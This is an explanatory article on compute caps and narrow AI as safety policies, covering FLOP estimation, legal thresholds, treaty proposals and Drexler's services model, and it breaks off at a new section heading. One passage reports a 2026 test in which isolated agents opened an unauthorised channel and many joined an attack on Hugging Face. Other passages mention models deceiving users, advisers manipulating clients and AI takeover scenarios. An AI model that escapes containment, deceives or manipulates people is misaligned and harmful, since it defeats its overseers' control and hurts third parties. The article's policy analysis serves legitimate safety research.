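# Compute caps and narrow AI as safety strategies

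## What is being limited: compute, capability and generality

Compute caps and narrow AI are two proposals for making artificial intelligence safer. A compute cap forbids anyone to use more than a set amount of computation to train or run an AI system. A policy of narrow AI favours many specialised systems, each competent in one domain, over a single system that can take on almost any task. The same people often support both, because they expect the most capable general systems to be the most dangerous. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, gives the usual examples of these dangers: help with chemical and biological weapons, more effective cyberattacks, and dangerous abilities not yet observed in existing models. A cap restricts an input to AI, while a preference for narrow systems restricts the range of tasks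 the finished system can do.

### Counting compute

"Compute" can mean the machines or the work they do. The work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed is the number of operations it performs each second, written FLOP/s. Anyone drafting a limit has to choose between limiting the size of the machine and limiting the number of operations, because the two rules would apply to different projects. A thousand chips running for 290 days, for example, do the same work as ten thousand running for 29.

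Training compute is all the operations that go into producing a model. Inference compute is the operations that go into running it afterwards. Two rules of thumb estimate them, and both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so running the model costs about 2 operations per parameter per token. Training starts with the same pass through the model. A second, backward pass then works out how to change each parameter so as to reduce the error, and this costs about twice as much as the first pass, or 4 operations. Together that makes 6:

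- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. For these models, the training formula also counts only active parameters. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion of them for any one token. *UberWeb* (2026) therefore puts the compute used to train the model on 17 trillion tokens at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give an answer about thirty times too high.

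Both rules are rough. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) reports a fuller count for three Llama 2 models that is 12 to 20 percent above the rule of 6. The rule of 2 leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, which can be a substantial share of the total when inputs are long. Errors of this size hardly matter for the thresholds lawmakers have set, which are a factor of ten apart, but they would matter to a company working just under a hard limit.

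Working out what size of model a compute budget allows also requires a ratio of training tokens to parameters. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find how best to divide a fixed budget between a larger model and more text. They found that model size and the amount of text should increase in proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

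If a model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, training compute is 6 × 20 = 120 times the square of the number of parameters. A budget of 10^24 FLOP, an example also used in *MLSYSIM* (Reddi, 2026), is then enough to train a model of about 91 billion parameters (the square root of 10^24 / 120) on 1.8 trillion tokens. Training time depends on the hardware. An H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, but by Reddi's figures large training runs typically achieve only 30 to 45 percent of the peak. At 40 percent, 1,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^17 operations per second and finish the training run in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

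Running this model takes about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a reply of 1,000 tokens uses less than a billionth of the compute used in training. Training takes 6 operations per parameter per token and running takes 2, so total inference compute exceeds training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For this model, that is 5.5 trillion tokens, which a hundred million people would reach in 55 days if each used 1,000 tokens a day.

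Meta's largest Llama 3 model is a full-scale example of the formulas. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta budgeted 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for a model with 405 billion parameters and used up to 16,000 H100s at 38 to 43 percent of their peak speed. At that rate, training would take a little over two months without interruption. Meta's experiments pointed to about 41 tokens per parameter as the best ratio at that scale, so the figure of 20 is a convention, and the best ratio varies with the data and the method.

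Developers of small models deliberately depart from it much further. Alibaba trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3-1.7B on 36 trillion tokens, more than 20,000 per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers do this because a small model with very long training is cheap to run. Developers can therefore use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for inference, and a limit on only one of the two would still allow this trade-off.

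There is also no agreed standard for what belongs in the total. Most estimates of training compute cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. A limit that covered only pre-training would miss the training that follows, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model generates trial answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the compute for three steps in this later stage: generating the answers, passing them through a reference copy of the model, and updating the parameters. By the rules of thumb, these steps take 2, 2 and 6 operations per parameter for every token generated, or about 10 in total.

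### From compute to capability

The case for limiting compute rests on its connection with capability, meaning what a system can do and how well. That connection is real but loose. For example, the language model Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher, because its compute was better divided between model size and training data.

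More compute smoothly lowers a model's average error in predicting text, but practical abilities improve less evenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites early versions of GPT-3, which could do almost no arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Each year, better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. A fixed number of FLOP therefore does not correspond to a fixed level of capability, and a rule written in FLOP needs either regular revision or a justification for tolerating the drift.

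Compute appeals to regulators because they can control access to it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects. Large clusters of chips use a lot of power and are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply them, and a handful of companies dominate key steps in making them.

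### Thresholds and caps

Lawmakers have so far used training compute mainly as a threshold above which legal duties begin. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry "systemic risk", as the European Commission's guidelines explain in a copy hosted by PPC Land (2025). The total includes compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The Commission can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk itself. The developer may still build and sell such a model, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure the model's safety and security.

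In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for reporting to the government. It was the first compute threshold in force anywhere. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. California's legislature passed a bill with its own threshold, but the governor vetoed the bill.

The table shows how large a model each of these amounts can train, using the same assumptions as the example above. Compute grows with the square of model size, so ten times the compute can train a model only about three times as large.

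| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Time on 1,000 H100s | Legal meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 billion | 0.6 trillion | 3 days | EU: one sign that a model is general-purpose |
| 10^24 FLOP | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 29 days | None in the EU Act or the US order |
| 10^25 FLOP | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 10 months | EU: presumption of systemic risk |
| 10^26 FLOP | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 8 years | US order of 2023, since revoked: reporting |

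Unlike a threshold, a compute cap forbids development above the line, however careful the developer is and however many reports it files. Sastry and colleagues discuss one way to build such a cap into hardware, by physically limiting how chips connect to one another. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, 2 of them above 10^26, and projected that between 103 and 306 would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. Under a threshold, that growth means more reports for developers to file and for the regulator to review. A cap at 10^25 FLOP would have ruled out about 30 models that people were already using, along with most of the industry's plans.

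### Narrow, general and autonomous

A general system handles a wide range of tasks, including ones that nobody built it for. A narrow system is competent only in a bounded domain or task. Both terms describe the range of tasks a system can do, not how well it does them. A chess program that beats every human but can do nothing else is narrow, while a small chatbot that translates, summarises and writes code is general, though it does all three rather badly.

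Range is also separate from compute. The formula of 6 operations per parameter per token applies whatever the tokens represent, and *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses it for models trained only on chemistry. European regulators' guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The compute threshold is low and only indicative. The law firm BCLP, in *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025), equates it with a model of about one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. According to another law firm, Freshfields, the guidelines do not count a model above 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech or sharpen images, and may count one below the threshold if its abilities are broad enough.

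With 10^23 FLOP as the dividing line, all four combinations are possible.

| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 10^23 FLOP** | A small model trained only on chemistry | Llama-3.2-1B, about 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP |
| **Above 10^23 FLOP** | A large model that only transcribes speech | Llama 3 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

A cap at this line would forbid everything in the bottom row, including the harmless transcriber. A rule against general systems would forbid everything in the right-hand column, including a one-billion-parameter chatbot that runs on a phone. Both policies would forbid Llama 3 405B and allow the small chemistry model. Large narrow systems are the least familiar of the four kinds (the guidelines describe a type of model there but name no product), so in practice a cap falls mostly on general systems. That is probably why the two policies are so often proposed together. But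 this pattern reflects what companies currently choose to build, and a cap would change their choices. Small narrow models, in the top left-hand corner, are not necessarily safe either. Sastry and colleagues list narrow models with low compute and dangerous capabilities among the problems that compute governance cannot solve, and give specialised military AI as an example.

Autonomy is separate from both range and compute. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. A general chatbot that answers one question and stops has almost no autonomy, while a program that trades a single commodity all day without supervision is narrow but highly autonomous.

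Autonomy can add to the risks of a general system. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Someone worried chiefly about such events might want to restrict autonomy directly, which neither a compute cap nor a preference for narrow systems does.

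There are four broad positions on these limits. Supporters of a compute cap would forbid training, and in some versions running, any model above a fixed amount of computation, whatever the model is for. Supporters of narrow systems would build many tools with limited abilities instead of one all-purpose system, however much compute each tool needs. Those who would govern general systems by other means accept that companies will build them and ask for tests, audits and safeguards before models pass certain levels of capability. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, took this position in the September 2026 essay that La Tercera describes. Opponents of any special limits distrust the regulator more than the technology, or expect the largest companies to write the rules and shut out their competitors. The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam raised both objections to Amodei's later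 proposals in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

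## The case for a hard cap on compute

### Stunting and artificial stupidity

The idea of making an AI safer by giving it less hardware is older than the language models it would now apply to. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) called it "stunting" and considered it as a way to control superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. A builder could run such a system on slow hardware or with little memory, or withhold information from it. Bostrom pointed out that a system limited too little may still be clever enough to find a way around the limit by making itself cleverer, while one limited too much is safe but useless, or at least no better than ordinary software. He also noted that stunting one machine doesn't stop another builder from making the unlimited version, perhaps only a little later.

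Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, looked for a level between the two extremes, using the human mind as their standard. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human ability at all kinds of tasks.) They surveyed the limits of human thinking and recommended which ones a builder should copy, either by restricting the machine's computing power and memory or by deliberately making it worse at certain tasks.

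In both works, a careful builder stunts its own machine. A compute cap applies to everyone, so it deals with Bostrom's worry about the other builder. His dilemma still applies to the choice of where to set the cap. The caps in the two most detailed proposals differ by a factor of 1,000.

### Why compute is the thing to limit

A rule for everyone has to limit something that a regulator can count and withhold. Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make compute suitable. It is detectable because large clusters are hard to hide, and excludable because sellers can turn buyers away. It is quantifiable, so a law can set a numerical limit and an auditor can check it. Its supply is also concentrated. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures the great majority of those chips, and a few companies such as Nvidia,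 AMD and Google design them.

Sastry and colleagues offer these four properties as reasons why governments can govern AI through compute at all. A government could also use them to require reports or to steer chips towards researchers it favours, so they make a cap feasible without showing that it is a good idea. To show that, supporters of a cap also need to argue that more compute brings more danger and that other ways of finding the danger come too late.

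### A cap at 10^27 FLOP

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, proposes two hard limits on compute in *Keep the Future Human*'s chapter *How to not build AGI* (2025). No more than 10^27 FLOP could go into any model's output, and no AI system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. The second limit is the peak speed of about 100,000 H100 chips, which would take 116 days at that speed to perform 10^27 operations.

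Aguirre intends these limits only to stop a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. He would deal with AGI through strict legal liability and licensing for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, with the cap as a backstop. He calls compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, but defends using it because people can measure and verify it.

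A company could evade a limit on training compute by training a model just under the limit, then improving it further or using its answers to train a second model, and counting only the last stage. The accounting rules in *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes* prevent this by counting every computation that could have changed a given output, including inference, training and data preparation. If some of the data came from another AI model, that model's compute counts too, and so on back until the chain reaches material that a person has significantly changed.

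For a fine-tuned model, which is an existing model that a developer has trained further, the total includes the compute used to train the original model, fine-tune it and prepare the fine-tuning data. For a distilled model, which learns from the outputs of another, usually larger model, the total includes the training of both. Suppose a company trains a large model with 9.9 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it to teach a small one, which takes another 2 × 10^25. The small model's own training used 2% of the 10^27 FLOP cap, but its total is 1.01 × 10^27, which exceeds the cap.

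Trial models that people look at and discard do not count towards the total, so a company could run any number of experiments, each below the cap, on the way to its final model. Read literally, the rule also requires a developer who trains on an unedited web page written by a chatbot to add the chatbot's training compute to the total. The developer will seldom know that they have trained on such a page.

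Aguirre calls the introduction of the limits a "gate closure". *Keep the Future Human* gives an example in four steps:

1. The US executive branch, citing national security, tells companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. This applies to every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips made there. The government urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse.
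2. Within about a year, companies operating in the United States register all training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Chipmakers add controls to their hardware, so that any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) needs regular permission from a remote "governor" to continue computing.
3. The United States, China and any other countries that can manufacture advanced chips negotiate an agreement and found an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members impose equally strong hardware rules at home and restrict exports of high-end chips to countries that stay out.
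4. The chips report their use directly to the agency, and the agreed limits become law in the member countries. The agency can lower the limits to make up for better algorithms, or raise them if developers can offer something as strong as a provable guarantee of safety.

The pause would start before there is a way to check it, so at first it would depend on American influence over companies and on the companies' own good faith. This is a smaller problem than it would be with a lower cap, because very few companies can attempt a run of 10^27 FLOP.

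Aguirre also admits that the limits would become outdated. Faster chips would bring ever smaller clusters under the rules, and better algorithms might require a lower cap or make the cap irrelevant. He expects objections about privacy and surveillance whatever guarantees the scheme contains. He argues that the cap would give governments time to build something more durable.

### A cap at 10^24 FLOP

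Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set the limit a thousand times lower in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it using methods similar to today's. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, potentially for decades, until developers can build superintelligence safely. They say the political will for it does not yet exist, but MIRI has kept promoting the plan, most recently in its *Summary* (2026).

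The draft divides training runs into three bands. Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must first submit a compute estimate and give officials access to the training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing at the site. They check that it uses only methods on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body can order a pause if the model begins to show worrying abilities. The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

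Models trained before the treaty stay in use, however much compute went into them. Owners may give them up to 10^23 FLOP of further training. For Llama 3 405B, at about 10 operations per parameter per token, that would allow reinforcement learning on some 25 billion generated tokens. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Many are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and no treaty could recall them. A treaty could still prevent people from making them much stronger, which is the purpose of the separate limit on further training.

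The draft also specifies how to count operations. Scher and colleagues use either the actual number or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that using less precise numbers doesn't lower the count. Chips work faster at lower precision, and a company might otherwise argue that an 8-bit operation should count for less than a 16-bit one.

*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why MIRI's team chose these numbers. The aim is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe. But nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. The team compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It believed that the leading models of 2025 were not yet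 dangerous in the relevant sense but might be close, so it chose a level well below them.

A second reason is delay. The team imagined the treaty taking effect one or two years later, when better methods would get more out of 10^24 FLOP. It used an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, with signs that the recent pace is faster. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would achieve in two years what takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, which is more than the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that the team describes as near the frontier in 2025.

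The lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, is meant mainly to leave ordinary people alone. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and by Scher and colleagues' figures they take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, so a hobbyist will not cross the threshold by accident. (This assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent, it takes 18 days.) A run of 10^24 FLOP would take two years on the same hardware, and MIRI's team thinks inspectors might notice.

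A fixed cap on FLOP makes little sense if methods keep improving, so Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable. They regard this as regrettable but necessary. Most supporters of a cap do not go so far, and the prohibition is probably the hardest part of the plan to accept. But it makes the plan more consistent than a cap alone, because compute and algorithms both drive progress and a cap limits only compute.

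The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions for activities it considers safe, and the draft names safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exception could permit a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP, or make approval the default for runs in the monitored band. Two of the three examples are narrow uses. A developer could also seek an exception for a large model that only transcribes speech, which a plain cap would forbid. Aguirre's rules prohibit every model above their cap of 10^27 FLOP, whatever its purpose, although a transcription model is very unlikely to need that much compute.

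Scher and colleagues cite arms control as precedent. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits on warships so low that the signatories had to scrap dozens of them. These cases show that rival states can agree on a numerical limit, even one below what they already have. They show less about whether a fixed compute cap would keep limiting AI capability, because the same number of FLOPs produces more capable models each year, while the destructive power of a kiloton stays constant.

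They also acknowledge that their halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give governments some powers that an authoritarian could abuse. They think a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify these drawbacks. Readers who put the chance far lower, or who doubt that a halt would reduce it, will weigh the drawbacks differently.

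### Limits on chips, on time and on research

Other proposals set different thresholds. An earlier draft treaty, from 2023, suggested a ban above 10^24 FLOP, with safety regulation from 10^21. Unlike the MIRI draft, it would have prohibited possessing and using models above the ban threshold as well as developing them. Its parties would have met in Geneva at least once a year to revise that limit.

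In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) suggest limiting the chips themselves, so that nobody would be free to hold more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 (the chips that do most AI computing) without international monitoring. Eight H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed perform about 10^23 operations in a year, so a covert run of 10^24 FLOP would take a decade. A limit on chips restricts both training and inference, and an inspector can apply it by counting chips.

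In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed creating the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment, to give humanity time to prepare. A project that could have used 10^27 FLOP would then be limited to between 10^25 and 10^26 in the same time. Buterin would prefer to rely on liability rules first and keep the cut in reserve.

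The most recent proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would cap the share of its compute that an AI company may spend on making its models more capable, without limiting its total compute. In their example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on such research and 19 percent on serving customers. Under a 15 percent cap, it would have to move most of the research compute to customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on stronger measures. Because the cap is a percentage, the amount of research it permits grows as the company buys more chips.

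| Proposal | What it limits | Level | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 draft treaty | Training compute, and use of models above the line | 10^24 FLOP | Until an international agency has compelling evidence that it can build advanced AI safely |
| Aguirre | Training compute and speed of inference | 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s | Until an international agreement lifts it |
| Scher and colleagues | Training compute | 10^24 FLOP for new models, 10^23 for further training of old ones | Potentially decades |
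| Yudkowsky and Soares | Chips outside international monitoring | 8 top GPUs of 2024 | No set end |
| Buterin | The world's available compute | A cut of 90 to 99 percent | 1 to 2 years |
| Larsen and Dean | Share of a company's compute spent on capability research | 15 percent | Until a more durable policy replaces it |

### What each cap would stop

The next table shows how much the training caps differ in practice, assuming H100s run at 40 percent of peak speed. It scales costs in proportion to compute, starting from MIRI's estimate that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. A run of that size takes about 700,000 chip-hours, so the estimate implies about $1.40 per H100-hour. The estimate covers only the compute for the run itself, not salaries, data or failed experiments.

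| Limit | Chips and days | Rough cost | Known models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins) | 16 H100s for 18 days | $10,000 | Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-1.7B, Chinchilla and nearly every well-known chatbot |
| 10^23 FLOP (further training of old models) | 1,000 H100s for 3 days | $100,000 | Does not apply to original training |
| 10^24 FLOP (Scher and colleagues, 2023 draft treaty) | 1,000 H100s for 29 days | $1 million | Trinity Large (1.3 × 10^24), DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24), DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10^24), gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10^24), Llama 3 405B (3.8 × 10^25) |
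| 10^27 FLOP (Aguirre) | 100,000 H100s for 293 days | $1 billion | None in early 2025, according to Aguirre |

The monitored band would include some small models. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B can run on a laptop, but its long training took about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP by the rule of 6. Under the MIRI draft, a company wanting to train a similar model would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

A ban at 10^24 FLOP would also reach far beyond the leading laboratories. Many start-ups and universities can afford to spend a million dollars, so the authorities would have to watch many possible offenders. MIRI's team acknowledges that 1,000 chips are much harder to notice than 100,000, but it gave this less weight than the danger of setting the cap too high.

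The higher cap restricts only a handful of companies, but the largest training runs may be closer to it than they were. Kumar and Manning counted two models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán (2024), of the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If that pace has continued, the largest runs will pass 10^27 FLOP by about the end of 2026. Outsiders may not be able to tell which model passes it first, because confident estimates exist only for some models. Aguirre's cap would have stopped nobody when he proposed it, but governments that adopted it now could have to tell companies to abandon runs already under way.

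### Why not test the model instead

Supporters of a compute cap acknowledge that it is crude. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training according to what the trained system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this in advance. They support limiting compute instead because the number of operations a planned run will use can be calculated before it starts.

MIRI's team explains that the scaling laws AI companies use to plan their models do not make capability predictable. The laws predict a model's average error on text, which has no practical meaning by itself. To turn that figure into a warning, a forecaster would have to connect it to test scores, and then connect those scores to what the model can do in the world, which is notoriously difficult. The laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same. They work reasonably well for a company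 scaling up its own training methods, but badly for a regulator who has to anticipate everyone's.

The remaining option is to test models after training, but by the time a test finds something dangerous, the model already exists. Aguirre points out that a company that has spent a great deal on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it, and that somebody may leak or steal it. Scher and colleagues add that governments would then have to control inference as well as training, which requires much more invasive supervision. If the model could do AI research, its users might also discover methods that need less compute, which would undermine the hardware limits.

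*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, would ban AI systems based on their capabilities rather than the compute used to train them. It covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would also ban systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. These definitions describe the danger much better than a FLOP threshold does, but they are harder to apply. Current models already lie to their users at times, as Scher and colleagues note, so a strict reading of the deception clause might cover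 products now on sale, while a lenient reading might cover nothing until it is too late. The bill partly addresses this problem by pausing all advanced development until a new federal department has written its rules, and by requiring companies to submit their plans before they start.

Opponents of caps can also use the argument from ignorance. If nobody knows what a model trained with a given amount of compute will be able to do, then nobody knows that 10^24 FLOP is safe or that 10^25 is not. MIRI's team accepts this and calls its own threshold a gamble. The uncertainty is a reason to cap compute, but it doesn't determine where the cap should be, and by itself it would justify a cap at almost any level.

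Some evidence supports the lower cap. People have used models above 10^24 FLOP for several years, and none has caused anything like the catastrophe that MIRI fears, so a new model below that line, made with the same methods, is unlikely to cause one. This reasoning depends on the methods staying the same, which is why the list of approved techniques and the restrictions on research are so important to the MIRI draft. Aguirre's cap has no similar record, because nobody had trained a model with 10^27 FLOP when he suggested it. He can accept this because liability and licensing are meant to address dangerous systems below his cap. Without them, the cap would allow many systems that he considers unsafe.

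Supporters of a cap also want tests. In the MIRI draft's monitored band, officials can ask for copies of the model during training and stop the run if they dislike what they find. Scher and colleagues would rely on testing where they expect a missed warning to be survivable, and want a fixed limit elsewhere.

Lifting the cap would require the kind of judgement the cap was meant to avoid. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that it is still unclear what conditions should be met before such limits are relaxed. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring years of demonstrated success in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), agreement among experts that its methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Each condition requires someone to predict how a system more powerful than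 any existing one will behave. A halt would give researchers more time to learn how to make such predictions, but they would have to learn mostly from models below the cap.

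## The case for many narrow systems

A compute cap applies to a system regardless of its purpose. Supporters of narrow AI start from the jobs they want AI to do, and argue that no single job requires a system that can do all of them.

Advocates of narrow systems give three reasons for preferring them, and often treat them as one. A narrow system has fewer abilities that could do harm. It is easier to test, because the tester can write down what it is supposed to do. And when many separate systems share the work, no single system controls very much. Each of these can be true without the others. A model that only designs poisons is easy to test but extremely dangerous. A model that only recommends videos has few abilities but is hard to test, because people disagree about what a good recommendation is. A company that owns a thousand narrow tools has divided the work among many systems but still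 controls all of them.

### General capability without a general agent

The engineer Eric Drexler gives the most complete picture of a world run on bounded systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He wrote it at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, partly as a reply to Bostrom. Safety researchers at the time tended to imagine advanced AI as one mind-like agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. Drexler instead described AI systems as products of research and development that perform tasks for somebody. He calls these tasks services, and they include translating a letter and steering a car.

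His argument that services can add up to general intelligence has three steps:

1. Advances in AI will gradually automate human tasks of every kind.
2. AI research and development consists of human tasks, such as designing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and testing new network designs.
3. AI will therefore gradually automate AI development too, until developing a new service is itself a service that people can order.

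When no existing system can do what a customer needs, the customer orders a new one that can. Together, the services can do whatever a general agent could, because new ones can be made as needed, but no single service needs to be general. Drexler (2019) makes this point in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, by saying that the C of "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as the G in AGI.

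The scheme depends on separating learning from doing. A person uses the same brain for both, but developers can use one system to train a translator and then release the translator without the ability to learn or build anything. They collect experience from all the copies in use, train a new version centrally and test it before release. AI can improve quickly this way, with AI systems doing most of the development work, although no system ever modifies itself.

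Translation is Drexler's favourite example, partly because it shows that a bounded system can know a great deal. A superb translator would need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry. Yet each job only turns one text into another, and a developer who optimises for quality and speed will remove any computation that doesn't help to translate. Bostrom had argued that an AI with almost any long-term goal would have reason to gather resources and protect itself, but a job that ends in seconds gives a system no such reason, however much it knows.

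Advice is a harder case, because a clever adviser might manipulate its client. Drexler's solution is for developers to score the adviser on the results its plan would have if adopted, rather than on actual results. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if the client follows it and nothing otherwise, and the client has a 50 percent chance of following it. Scored on actual results, the adviser expects 5, and it can raise this to 9 by manipulating the client until the chance is 90 percent. Scored on the results if adopted, it gets 10 whether or not it manipulates the client. Drexler admits that competition could spoil this, because the most seductive advice may sell best.

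He also concedes that there is no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that advanced services would make such agents easier to build. He expects somebody to build them unless others prevent it, and hopes that strong AI-based security services will exist by then. He acknowledges that criminals could use the services too, and that a group of interacting services might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

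Drexler also offered the services model as a description of where AI was heading, and part of that description now looks wrong. He called generality "a challenge, not a default", and found it hard to imagine one system generalising across all of human knowledge. The largest AI companies have since built their businesses on models that attempt roughly that. He could reply that today's agents mostly carry out tasks that people set, and so still count as services. But the market has not produced the division of labour he expected, so anyone who wants it for safety will have to bring it about deliberately.

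### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and claims that the most acute risks arise when a system has a high degree of all three. A system that lacks one of them can still be very useful. His examples are a trustworthy personal assistant that is general and autonomous but has limited ability, a self-driving car that is autonomous but narrow, and a highly capable general system that is largely unable to act by itself.

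Removing one property might help. A weak system that pursues a bad plan will probably fail. A car's driving software cannot hire a lawyer or copy itself to another computer, however well it drives. A passive system relies on a person to carry out its suggestions, and the person may refuse.

Aguirre builds this into the liability rules that would accompany his cap. The developer and operator of a system with all three properties would face strict liability, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Liability would also be joint and several, meaning the victim could claim the full amount from any responsible company. Executives could face criminal charges in some cases. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based rules by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, or has sufficient guarantees of safety and control. Aguirre hopes that companies would then not build full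 AGI until they trusted it enough to risk their leaders' freedom.

This is a case against one combination of properties, and narrowness is only one way to avoid it. A general model that only answers questions would also qualify for the lighter rules. But some of the three properties are easier to restore than others. A programmer can turn a passive chatbot into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop, whereas teaching a car's driving software to write contracts would mean building another system. Narrowness therefore looks like the more reliable safeguard, provided that a narrow model stays narrow.

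The claim about where danger concentrates is also a judgement. It is most plausible for systems that escape human control and less plausible for deliberate misuse. The poison-designing model has neither autonomy nor generality, but a murderer who uses it can supply both.

### Why specialisation may suit machines better than people

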